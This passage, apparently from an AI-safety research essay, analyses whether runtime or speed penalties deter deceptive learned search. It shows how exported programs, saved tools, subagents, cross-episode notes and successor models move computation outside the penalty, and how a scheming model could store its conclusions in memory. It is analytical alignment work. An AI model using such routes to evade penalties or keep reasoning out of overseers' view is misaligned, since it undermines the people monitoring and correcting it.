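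Hubinger at first expected the smallest circuit to store a policy for each task. But stored policies take up more room with every new task, while a general learning method stays about the same size. If each stored policy takes 50 gates and a circuit that searches takes 12,010, the circuit that stores policies is smaller for up to 240 tasks, and the one that searches is smaller for 241 or more.

The strength of this reply depends on the measure used. Circuit size counts every entry in a table, but a program can jump straight to the entry it needs. Christiano agreed in a later discussion that a table is then always faster than learning, though the program still needs time to read its input. A table covering every possible 300-bit input would also have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so for varied tasks the practical alternative to learning is a mixture of stored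 answers and computation. One commenter gave the example of chess endgames. Complete tables take up petabytes, while a program that computes them takes up kilobytes, so a system under pressure to save both time and space would probably store the common endgames and compute the rest.

Experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, support part of Hubinger's reply. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Each process moves among ten states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. When the set was small, the network learned to identify which process had produced a sequence and retrieve that process's stored probabilities, much like Shah's if-statements. When the set was large enough, the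 network learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked for processes it had never seen.

For sets of sizes in between, the network learned the general method first and went back to stored answers after more training. The return took longer for larger sets, so Gibson and colleagues hypothesized a second threshold, beyond which the network can no longer store the processes reliably and keeps the general method permanently. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found similar shifts in three other settings, including fitting straight-line relationships to examples. They explain the shifts as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. Longer training could also bring memorization back in their experiments, and the time this took grew more than proportionally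 with the number of tasks.

So a general method can beat stored answers when tasks are varied enough, but the length of training also matters. These experiments had no runtime penalty. The networks' capacity limited how much they could store, and capacity resembles circuit size more than running time. The general method they learned was a direct calculation that counts what followed each state earlier in the sequence, not a search through candidate policies. The results are therefore evidence against a giant table, but they are compatible with Shah's fallback position, that good rules for solving a problem directly would beat a search.

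If training does favour stored answers over search, the forwarding problem disappears, but the resulting model may be of little use. Hubinger's example in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is a model that simulates balls bouncing in a box. If the balls mostly hit their near neighbours during training, a preference for speed rewards a model that checks only for those collisions, and that model fails once the balls mix. Hubinger adds that more varied training data might fix this, but more variety also gives search its advantage over stored answers.

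### What the proof says about deception

Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger's proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means and would work for any other property. For example, if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks runs a policy with more than 400 gates on one of them, the same steps produce a single task whose smallest circuit also runs such a policy. The proof doesn't use the fact that the circuit searches, either. It shows that a question about a set of tasks and a question about a single task have the same answer.

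Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than his use of it. He said the account of search was meant to make the assumptions believable, and that he would be less confident in them for other properties. This seems right, but it means the proof adds no evidence that small circuits are deceptive. That evidence has to come from the claim that fast searches find simple policies and that simple policies are often deceptive, which nobody has yet tested under a runtime penalty.

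Defenders of speed penalties can also reply that a preference for simplicity has the same problem. *Musings on the Speed Prior* concedes that the shortest search program need not look for the shortest solutions. Dovetailing, for example, sometimes passes over a short program for a faster one. This weakens the case for replacing a preference for speed with one for simplicity, but it doesn't show that a penalty on the whole model is enough.

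Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his original question, but he didn't take it as a reason to abandon speed penalties. He asked whether the problem came from the search for small circuits or from an inner search that lacked the same safeguard. If penalizing computation makes outer training safe without making it much less effective, developers could try to reward models for taking the same precaution in their own searches.

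Christiano described how this might work for a model that makes long-range forecasts. A human evaluator can't wait decades to see whether a forecast comes true, so they judge it partly by how the model arrived at it. Suppose the model searched without the precaution and reported the forecast of a predictor that did well on past data. If a search with the precaution would have found a different predictor, an evaluator who understands why the precaution matters should trust the second predictor's forecast more. Training on such judgements would then favour models that search safely. Christiano thought it totally unclear whether a speed penalty could work recursively in this way, but plausible enough that he didn't dismiss the idea. The evaluator would need to know how the model had searched, which they couldn't work out from its total runtime alone.

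## The view that exported solutions escape the penalty

In Hubinger's argument, a large policy at least adds to the gate count of the circuit that runs it. But if a model writes the policy out and another machine runs it, the penalty doesn't limit how long the policy runs.

### Why the bound disappears

This follows from the definitions of the costs. If outer training selects the model with the lowest total for finding a solution and writing it out, then the solution s that it exports and any equally good alternative s′ satisfy

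S(s) + w(s) ≤ S(s′) + w(s′)

Unlike the inequality for solutions run inside the model, this one doesn't include the number of steps each solution takes to run, so s can be slower than s′ by any amount, provided s takes fewer steps to find and write.

In the running example, exporting A takes 1,040 steps (1,000 to find it and 40 to write it), and exporting B takes 1,540. If A took a million steps per run instead of 400, exporting it would still take 1,040, and training would still select it.

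| Runs, N | Lowest cost if run inside | Lowest cost if exported | Uncharged steps, A | Uncharged steps, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 (A) | 1,040 (A) | 400 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,600 (B) | 1,040 (A) | 800 | 100 |
| 10 | 2,000 (B) | 1,040 (A) | 4,000 | 500 |
| 500 | 26,500 (B) | 1,040 (A) | 200,000 | 25,000 |

A model that can do either will export A in every row, even where it would run B if it couldn't export. With 500 runs, the number of steps the penalty counts falls from 26,500 to 1,040, while the number machines actually run rises from 26,500 to 201,040.

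Training that makes fast solutions easier to find also helps less when solutions are exported than when the model runs them internally. If it cut B's search to 1,100 steps, finding and exporting B would take 1,140 steps, which is still more than A. B would take fewer steps than A only if its search were shorter than A's.

Leaving out run time does no harm when every candidate takes equally long to run. For this reason, *SimAuthor* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to write and revise scientific simulators, leaves evaluation time out of its comparison of methods. That comparison is not a training penalty, but the same reasoning would justify leaving run time out of one. The reasoning does not apply to A and B, because their run times differ by a factor of eight.

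### When exporting costs less than running inside

Exporting saves the run cost but adds the cost of writing. If the model needs the result, it also has to read the result back, which takes, say, q steps. Exporting then costs less when S + w + q is less than S + N·f. The search cost is the same on both sides, which leaves

w + q < N·f

Exporting reduces the runtime penalty if reading the result takes fewer than 360 steps for a single run of A, or fewer than ten for a single run of B. It therefore reduces the penalty most for the slowest solutions.

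If every run returns its own result, q grows with N too. Suppose each result takes 60 steps to read. Exporting A then saves steps from the first run, but exporting B never does, however many times it runs, because reading each of B's results takes more steps than computing it.

For language models, the left side of the condition often stays nearly constant while the right side grows. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare writing a program with working through the same computation in words. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, about as many as a loop that checks ten. In prose, the model has to go through the numbers one by one. They argue that, for any token budget, a large enough problem will fit within it as a program but not as prose. Their token count includes the prompt, the model's output, and the tool's input and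 output, so it includes q but not the tool's running time.

A short program may also depend on data that the model didn't have to write. One of Lin and Xu's examples solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with a single short command, but only because the million coefficients are already in memory. Typing them in would take over a million tokens. Exporting would still be better, since solving the equations by hand takes hundreds of millions of operations.

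Savings on ordinary mathematics problems are smaller. In *SymCode* (2025), models that solved problems by writing code used 699 output tokens on average, compared with 2,991 for models that reasoned in prose. Having the models debug their own code raised the average to 890, which reduced the saving by less than a tenth. These figures exclude the computer time used to run the code.

### What the penalty favours in an exported solution

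Among exported solutions that do a task equally well, the penalty favours those that are quick to find and short to write. Short programs are often slow to run. Suppose the task is to check whether any two numbers in a list add up to a given total. The obvious program tries every pair and might take 30 tokens to write. A faster one sorts the list and then works inwards from both ends, which might take 60. On a list of a million numbers, the obvious program may have to try about 500 billion pairs, while the faster one needs roughly 20 million comparisons. A length penalty favours the obvious program by 30 tokens, plus any extra reasoning needed to think of sorting.

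This makes the problem in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* worse. Simple policies already had the advantage of being quick to find. With exporting, they are also quick to write, and the time they take to run no longer counts against them. A runtime penalty then acts on exported solutions much like a preference for simplicity, which Hubinger hoped a speed prior would avoid.

### Plans, programs, tools and successor agents

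The amount of work that escapes the penalty depends on what kind of solution the model writes out.

A plan that someone carries out step by step has to name each step, so a plan with 200 steps takes about ten times as long to write as one with 20. The penalty therefore somewhat discourages plans with many steps, but not plans with steps that take long to carry out, because "drive to Edinburgh" is about as short to write as "turn off the light".

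A program can repeat a step without writing it out again, so its length doesn't determine how long it runs. Adding one zero to a loop's limit makes the loop run ten times as long. The running time may also depend on inputs that don't exist yet when the model writes the program.

A reusable tool is a program that stays available after the task the model wrote it for. The penalty on that task covers finding and writing the tool once, but N keeps rising with every later use, including uses by other models. If 10,000 later tasks each ran the tool five times, A would take 20 million steps in total and B would take 2.5 million. The penalty on those later tasks might count the tokens for calling the tool and reading its answer, but that number is the same for A and B.

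If the model can use a successor agent, the search can escape the penalty too. Instead of taking 1,000 steps to find A, the model could write a 60-token instruction telling another agent to find a way of looking things up in the list and then use it. The penalty would count little more than 60 steps, far fewer than the 1,040 for exporting A. The successor could take a million steps on its own search and then export its solution in turn. Lucassen described a version of this danger when he considered giving models an outside tool that tests programs. He warned that if models could use the tool without penalty, any search inside a submitted program would also go unpenalized, which is the opposite of what the penalty is for.

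A successor doesn't have to search, though. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, which tries out many options and picks one, from control, which steers towards a result in a single attempt, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. A search can produce a controller that doesn't search. In the comments, Demski adds that a controller might have a model of the world and a goal and still use little processing power, so limiting processing power to eliminate searching models might not eliminate such a controller. Even a penalty that counted a successor's running time would therefore mainly affect successors that search or compute at length.

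### What it takes to escape entirely

An exported solution's running time goes entirely unpenalized only if the penalty doesn't count the later steps, running the solution doesn't delay or spoil the result that training grades, and the penalized model doesn't have to read back anything that grows with the running time. Any of these conditions can fail in a real training setup.

If a model writes a plan and then carries it out itself, a penalty on the whole task counts both the writing and the execution. The bound for solutions run internally therefore still applies, with the steps spent writing the plan added. However, *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reports Colognese's observation that a model with memory can store information in one training episode (a single attempt at a task) and retrieve it in another, which weakens a speed penalty. Suppose a model finds A in one episode,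 saves it, and runs it in each of the next ten. The penalty counts 400 steps for each run, but only in episodes where the model already has A saved. The episode in which it settled for A, instead of going on to find B, includes no steps spent running A. If training scores each episode separately, no score directly rewards the extra search that would have found B.

A time limit restores some pressure towards speed, because a solution that runs too long produces no result to grade. Suppose a solution must finish 500 runs within 100,000 steps. A would take 200,000 steps and fail, while B would take 25,000 and pass. But a third solution that took 199 steps per run would also pass, so the limit, like a worst-case penalty, wouldn't favour B over it.

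A reward for fast results goes further. Suppose each outside step lowers the score by a fraction ρ of what a step inside the model does. The total cost becomes S + w + ρ·N·f, and the bound returns in a new form:

f(s) − f(s′) ≤ (S(s′) + w(s′) − S(s) − w(s)) / (ρN)

With 500 runs, a ρ of 0.003 is enough for B to beat A, but with one run, ρ would have to be above 1.4, meaning that an outside step would have to be penalized more than an inside one. The number of runs needed for B to beat A grows as ρ shrinks, and when ρ is zero, no number is enough.

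Some exported work is meant mainly to run fast. Import AI (2026) describes KernelEvolve, a Facebook system that uses language models to write kernels so that hundreds of other models run more efficiently. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) proposes a training environment based on speedruns, which are contests to train a small language model in record time. Beating the last record would earn a positive reward. Such a reward covers running time only if the contest measures it, and Bakouch says that one version of the contest is less about making the program fast than about finding the best method.

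The pressure also applies only to runs graded during training. If the grader tests a program on 20 numbers and users later run it on a million, the score reflects only the run on 20 numbers.

Reading back can account for most of the tokens a model processes. *CangjieBench* (2026) measured token use on tasks in a programming language with little training data. When Qwen3-Coder worked as an agent, it wrote less than 3% of the tokens, and nearly all the rest were documentation and earlier turns that it read. *SimAuthor* wrote about as many tokens as the same number of independent attempts, but used about 3.8 times as many in total because it carried earlier programs and feedback into each revision. A penalty on all tokens would heavily penalize this sort of back-and-forth, while a penalty on written tokens would leave most of the tokens uncounted.

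But a penalty on reading doesn't directly penalize running time. A program that runs for a million steps and prints "yes" takes almost no reading. The amount of reading grows with running time only if the model has to keep checking on a slow run. If it reads a 20-token progress report after every 100,000 steps, the million-step version of A adds 200 tokens of reading. That brings its total to 1,240, still below B's 1,540. A would have to run for more than 2.5 million steps, 50,000 times as long as B takes, before its total exceeded B's.

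### Why an exported solution might be fast anyway

Without a limit on their runtime, exported solutions can be slow, but the search might still select for speed. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger says that the criterion a search selects by becomes an objective of sorts, because so much selection goes into satisfying it. If speed is part of that criterion, the search will favour fast solutions wherever they run. A language model might learn to select for speed from the code in its training data, since programmers often write efficient code, or from other training tasks with time limits.

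The runtime penalty doesn't create this preference for fast exports, though, and can work against it. A search with a strong enough preference for speed to continue from A to B takes 500 extra steps. The penalty favours the search that stops at A, so the preference survives only if something else in training rewards it or if it adds very few steps to the search.

A search may also find fast solutions because they are cheaper to test. If the model runs each candidate to the end within its own charged computation, its search cost includes at least one full run of the solution it picks. For the input it tested, this gives

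f ≤ S

A search of 1,000 steps can't have tested a program that takes a million steps. This limits how long each run of an exported program can take, even though the penalty doesn't count any runs after export.

Christiano gives an example in which delegating to a search strengthens a weak preference for speed. Suppose outer training scores a program by its length in bits, plus half a bit for each doubling of its running time, with lower scores better. A program of 1,000 bits that takes 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps scores 2,000. A brute-force search that adds a full bit for each doubling could find that program in about 2³⁰⁰⁰ steps. The search takes few bits to describe, so it scores only about 1,500. Outer training therefore selects the search, which penalizes running time more heavily than outer training does. The example depends on counting the search's own running time, including its trial runs, and it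 would apply to exported solutions on the same condition.

A model can avoid that condition in several ways. It can test candidates on small inputs. On 20 numbers, a program that tries every pair makes at most 190 comparisons, which gives little indication of the 500 billion it may make on a million numbers. The model can also judge a program by reading it instead of running it. Or it can have another machine run the tests, so that the trial runs are not counted in S, just as the final runs are not counted in the total. When a model debugs its code with an outside interpreter, a one-second trial adds as many tokens as a one-hour trial if both print the same error.

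## Where the charged computation ends in a language-model agent

An exported solution escapes a runtime penalty only if it runs outside the computation that the penalty counts. Much of the disagreement about how far a penalty reaches is therefore about which computation it should count, and for a language-model agent there is more than one reasonable answer. Such an agent is a language model connected to a scaffold, software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls it writes, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. Computation can happen in the network's layers, in text that the model writes and reads back, on a computer that runs its code, in other agents, or in a model that the agent trains.

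### The fixed cost of a forward pass

The fixed number of layers in a standard transformer limits how many sequential steps it can take before it produces a token, but taking fewer steps doesn't shorten the pass. If a pass has room for 100 sequential steps, a 60-step solution and a 90-step solution take the same time to run, and a 110-step solution doesn't fit. The only pressure to shorten the 90-step solution comes from whatever else the network has to compute in the same layers.

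Developers can lower this cap. In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, the AI researcher Yonadav Shavit describes training a network as if it will always have its current allowance of computation, then changing the allowance and training again. This still doesn't penalize each step below the cap.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the cap on how many steps a model can compute in sequence between one piece of readable text and the next. They break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the operations in the longest chain. Adding 4,000 numbers in pairs, for example, takes 12 steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the count is at most 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

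Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the network's width (how many numbers it keeps for each token), n is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A network with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, running on a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 60 × 86, or 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only 60.

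By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a higher bound of 21,235 for one Gemma 4 model, but it used an automatic analyser. The two results may well be compatible, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own calculator gave depths about 28% above their hand counts for Gemma 3.

Some looped models are an exception to the fixed amount of computation per token. Looped models apply the same block of layers several times before producing a token, and in some the number of loops can vary. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a model called Ouro with a learned gate that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. The model can therefore use fewer loops for easy tokens and more for hard ones, much like the recurrent networks that had a ponder cost. On grade-school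 mathematics problems, *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that varying the depth by token gave higher accuracy than a fixed depth at every average number of loops.

A developer could penalize each loop in such a model. Ouro's standard training instead pushes the gate towards spreading its exits evenly over the possible depths. Further training, based on how much each extra loop improves the predictions, gave the best accuracy at every computing budget.

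Not every looped model varies its number of loops, though. Nanbeige-4.2-3B always loops twice. When *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) stopped it after one loop, its text became degenerate and its performance fell to zero.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI also used looping for part of its frontier model GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A length penalty counts each token once, however many loops produced it, so it leaves out the computation in any extra loops.

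### What written reasoning adds

Computer scientists have studied what a transformer can compute in one pass by comparing it with circuits. The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains those that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length, and whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together, so the depth is fixed because the number of layers is.

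Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that ordinary programs solve quickly. For example, a model might be given a list of direct rail links and asked whether a passenger can get from one station to another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that, under standard assumptions, a transformer of bounded depth can't answer such questions directly for maps of every size.

Widening the transformer is not a practical remedy. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that wide transformers of fixed depth remain in TC⁰, and that getting beyond TC⁰ by width alone would probably require width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input's length. But a transformer can solve the rail problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, it can double the length of the known routes in each round, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 stations.

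Written reasoning gets round the cap because each new token goes back in at the bottom of the network. As *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed, the gain depends on how many tokens the model can write. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, which use slightly different idealizations of the transformer:

| Reasoning tokens, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
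|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that take polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The proofs for the larger allowances have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes a token for each step, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, then looks back to the last time the machine was there and reads what it wrote. Running a solution of f steps takes about f tokens, so a length penalty counts the whole run, as in the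 formula for inside execution.

A length penalty can shorten this reasoning only so far. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an idealized transformer in which each attention head looks at one position at a time. They proved that to decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, a problem called parity, the transformer needs reasoning that grows at least in proportion to the string's length. If the reasoning were much shorter, someone could set some of the bits so that the transformer's answer no longer depended on the rest, but flipping any bit changes the correct answer. They also proved roughly linear lower bounds for multiplication, finding a median and the rail problem.

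They then trained real transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. The networks still succeeded when they wrote only about every third step of the running count, but failed when they wrote fewer. In that setting, a length penalty could have removed about two thirds of the reasoning, but not much more. Replacing the steps with meaningless dots helped much less than writing the steps, even when there were more dots than bits.

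Parity is in TC⁰, so some transformer could solve it in a single pass, but in practice transformers struggle to learn this on long strings. The theorems show which computations a network can perform, and gradient descent may find far fewer.

These limits affect a learned search. One pass can test many candidates in parallel if each test is short, but it can't run a candidate through thousands of steps that depend on one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that some planning problems probably have no shallow circuit. A longer computation has to use more passes or another machine. For some problems, even written reasoning is impractical. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems, have no reasoning of polynomial length unless P equals NP. A program that solves such a problem exactly would also be slow, but a length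 penalty counts only the tokens used to write the program.

### Why people disagree about written reasoning

Written reasoning is the output of one forward pass and the input to the next. If the charged computation is a single pass, every reasoning token is an exported output. A pass that writes "check each case in turn" takes the same number of steps as any other pass, and later passes do the checking. If the charged computation is the whole episode, the same tokens are part of the internal execution, because the model reads them while producing the answer that training grades.

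Training gives some support to both views. Each pass ends by sampling a token, and gradients don't flow through that step, so gradient descent can't trace how the choice of token affected later passes. This makes the passes look separate. But later passes also read the internal values of earlier ones through attention, and gradients do flow back along that route, so training adjusts earlier passes to be more useful to later ones. Reinforcement learning also connects the passes by scoring the whole episode. If writing "check each case in turn" leads to 2,000 more tokens and a worse total score, training makes the model less likely to write it. This scoring matters most for a runtime penalty, because a penalty can discourage a choice only if the resulting steps lower the score of the model that made it. A length penalty on the whole episode meets this condition for written reasoning, so that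 reasoning belongs inside the charged computation.

Sheffield and colleagues measure serial depth to learn how much a model can do without writing anything that a human could monitor, so they restart the count at each readable token. By their measure, a model that writes a million tokens has the same depth as it has in one pass at full text length. Their definition of an AI system includes agents that store memories and swarms of agents that communicate, but it excludes any computer that the model reaches through tool calls and any human it talks to. To apply a penalty to the same system, a developer would have to count the tokens of the entire swarm.

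Even within the episode, a token count only roughly measures computation. A length penalty encourages the model to compute more in each forward pass and write fewer tokens, up to the limit set by its layers.

In some designs, the model passes its internal state back to itself instead of a token. A penalty on written tokens does not cover those steps, though a developer could count the passes. Text-diffusion models raise a similar problem, since they draft many tokens at once and revise them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts the serial depth of one such model at up to 608,016 if the intermediate states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma model. If the states are readable, the bound is only 1.1 times the Gemma model's. A penalty on the final text would be the same in both cases and would leave out all the revisions. Experiments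 are needed to measure how much reasoning current models do without writing it down.

### What each measure counts

A developer could penalize the depth of the network, the tokens the model writes, its tool calls, the time until it finishes, or the money it spends. These measures give similar results for written reasoning but very different ones for work on other machines. The table shows what each measure counts when it applies to a single episode of the main model. It leaves out the separate penalties that some developers add for tool calls or subagents.

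| Where the work happens | Layers | Tokens written | Tool calls | Elapsed time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | All, as a fixed amount | One, whatever the pass computes | None | All | All |
| Written reasoning | Same fixed amount for each token | All | None | All | All |
| Code in an interpreter | None | The code, not the run | One per run | The run, if the model waits | The run, if someone bills for it |
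| Saved tool | None | The call | One per call | The run, if the model waits | The run, if someone bills for it |
| Subagents | None in the main model | Instructions only | One per launch | The slowest, if they work in parallel | All, if the bill includes them |
| Notes from earlier episodes | The passes that read them | Only the request to open them | One per file opened | Reading | Reading |
| Successor model | None in the main model | Training scripts and commands | One per command | Its training, but not its later use | Its training, but not its later use |

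A penalty that also counted the tokens the model reads would add most for an agent with a long memory file.

### Code run by an interpreter

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon uses to diagnose alarms in its fulfilment centres. When packages back up at a loading dock, the agent follows a written procedure with 44 possible checks, such as whether a robotic station's error rate is above a threshold. In the original version, a main agent passed each check to a subagent, which wrote code to query Amazon's databases, ran it, read the result and tried again if necessary.

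With Qwen3 32B, diagnosing an alarm took an average of 14,998 output tokens and 33.7 subagent turns. The subagent had to wait while the databases answered the queries, which added to the elapsed time but not to the token count.

The example also shows that running code outside the model can still take many tokens. The subagents used most of their turns to translate the same written instructions into the same queries for each alarm. The penalty would have counted all of that repeated writing, so it would have favoured saving the code for reuse.

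### Tools saved for reuse

Amazon's team saved a small program for each check. A subagent first worked through three example cases on the live system. A stronger model then used the record of that work to write the program, tested it on labelled cases and repaired it in up to three rounds. The agent now calls these saved programs and writes new code only when one is missing or fails.

Generating the library of 44 programs took about 800,000 tokens. With this library, output tokens per alarm fell from 14,998 to 6,225, and subagent turns fell from 33.7 to 18.7. If we count every token equally, the library saves more tokens than it took to generate after 92 alarms. Amazon has used it on more than 5,000. At the same saving per alarm, it would have saved about 43 million tokens, after subtracting those used to generate it.

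The tool-maker did the search and writing once, and N has already passed 5,000 alarms. But one model, GLM-4.7, wrote the tools, and other models call them. A training penalty on GLM-4.7's own tokens would not count the computation used on any of those alarms, and a penalty on the models that call the tools would not count the search that produced the tools. Neither penalty would directly favour a tool that runs faster.

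The tools did run fast in this case, cutting the median time per alarm by 42%. In a controlled test, calling them directly from the main agent instead of through a subagent gave a further 62% reduction. But Amazon's team had strict latency targets and measured the time, so these results don't show what a length penalty alone would produce.

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) notes that many systems generate a tool for one task and then discard it. When an agent does keep its tools, showing it the whole growing library fills its context with irrelevant tools and makes it harder to choose the right one, according to *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026). If each tool's description takes 50 tokens, a library of 1,000 tools adds 50,000 tokens of reading to every episode that loads all of it, which might be more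 than the tools save.

Raschka (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that a saved file describing a workflow can make a model more efficient because the model doesn't have to rediscover the steps. He adds that old files may hold back newer models that could find a better method. A runtime penalty that favors reusing an old method could delay the model's search for a new one.

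### Subagents

Amazon's original agent also delegated work to subagents. The main agent sent a short question and received a short answer, while the subagent's attempts stayed in its own text. The 14,998 tokens include both agents' text. A penalty on only the main agent's tokens would have left out all the code the subagents wrote.

The difference grows with the number of subagents. Suppose a main agent writes a 100-token instruction to each of ten subagents, and each of them writes 5,000 tokens in two minutes. The main agent has written 1,000 tokens, but the team has written 51,000. The subagents add about two minutes to the elapsed time if they work in parallel and twenty if they work one after another, although they write the same number of tokens and cost the same either way. Unlike a penalty on money, a penalty on elapsed time therefore favours large teams working in parallel.

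Current models can direct teams like this. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which draws on more than 20 billion tokens of trial use, reports that Astra can launch subagents, direct them and evaluate their work, and that some of the subagents can run other models. If the subagents are copies of the model in training, a developer can score the whole team during outer training and use the result to update the parameters they share. If they run another company's model, the developer can still add their tokens to the main model's penalty, but training changes only how the main model uses them and can't make the other model's own search faster.

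### Notes kept across episodes

Agents can also keep notes, files and working procedures from one episode to the next. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that turns successful attempts into written procedures and code. Over repeated runs, this cut its token use by up to 89.6%.

Shavit thinks this sort of memory could make a speed prior almost ineffective. A schemer without memory has to work out in every episode that it should behave well for now and what good behaviour would be. If it can save its conclusion outside its parameters, it has to do this reasoning only once. Shavit suggests treating all of training as one long episode, with the penalty for each thought spread over all of it.

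Let C be the cost of a thought, w the cost of writing down its conclusion, r the cost of reading the note in a later episode, and M the number of episodes that use it. The average cost per episode is then about

(C + w) / M + r

Suppose the thought takes 10,000 steps, and writing or reading the note takes 20. Without memory, the model runs 10,000 steps in every episode. With memory, it averages about 30 steps per episode over 1,000 episodes. As the number of episodes grows, the average approaches the 20 steps it takes to read the note.

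A limit on each episode wouldn't necessarily help. If the limit is 500 steps of this reasoning per episode, the model could do 100 steps, save its progress and continue in the next episode. It would finish after 100 episodes without coming near the limit in any of them.

The argument depends on how training assigns credit. If training compares models by their average score over many episodes, it counts both the early penalty for the long thought and the lower penalties later. If it scores each episode separately, the episode with the 10,000 steps still receives the full penalty, and the reductions appear only in later episodes. Training would then discourage the model from starting the long thought, unless the thought also helped in that episode. It would still favour reading a useful note that already existed, whoever had written it.

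The model's parameters are also a kind of memory across episodes, and Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty to make outer training store useful rules there. But gradient descent sets the parameters, while the model itself controls what it writes in a file. Shavit recommends avoiding memory across episodes for this reason. A developer can avoid it during training by deleting the agent's files after each episode, though this removes the chance to teach the agent to keep good notes.

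### Training a successor model

An agent that trains another model can move a great deal of work outside its own computation with very few tokens. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving an agent a small language model that has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to make the small model as good as possible at a particular benchmark. It has to find the training data, write the code and run the experiments itself.

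In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a Gemma model with four billion parameters to write short programs. It used one short command to start a training job on 203,178 examples. After nearly six hours, the job was 38% complete, with about nine hours to go, when it ran out of time. The agent then switched to 20,000 examples, fixed some errors and trained again. By the end of the run, the Gemma model's score on the benchmark had risen from 0 to 37.3%.

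The whole run took 104 turns and nine hours and twenty minutes. Using Claude cost $4.62. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for the chip, the hardware would cost about $23 to $28, five or six times as much. The agent changed its plan because of the ten-hour limit, not the number of tokens.

The agent's share of the cost depends on which model is used as the agent. Running all 28 combinations of small model and benchmark costs up to about $840 for hardware. Using GPT-5.2 as the agent adds less than $35, while using Qwen3 Max adds about $910. A penalty on the agent's own computation would therefore leave out nearly all the cost with GPT-5.2 and cover about half of it with Qwen3 Max.

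None of these figures includes the computation the successor does after its training ends, when it may answer millions of questions. The ten-hour limit doesn't cover that work either.

Agents are improving quickly at this work. In March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2% on the benchmark's weighted average, while the versions that the small models' developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.02% for a team of agents using GLM-5.2 and a library of published training methods.

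Developers are also beginning to train agents to train other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many such tasks, so that a language model can learn from the attempts. A length penalty on these tasks would count the agent's reasoning, scripts and commands, but not the hours its experiments run on the chip. The agent could therefore avoid several thousand tokens of thought about which experiment to run by starting them all and using more chip time.

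## Evidence from networks that plan internally

The arguments about solutions run inside a model depend on the assumption that trained networks find solutions and use them within their own computation. Researchers have tested this mostly on networks that play games, because in a game they can check the best line of play and recognise a plan.

### A network that plays Sokoban

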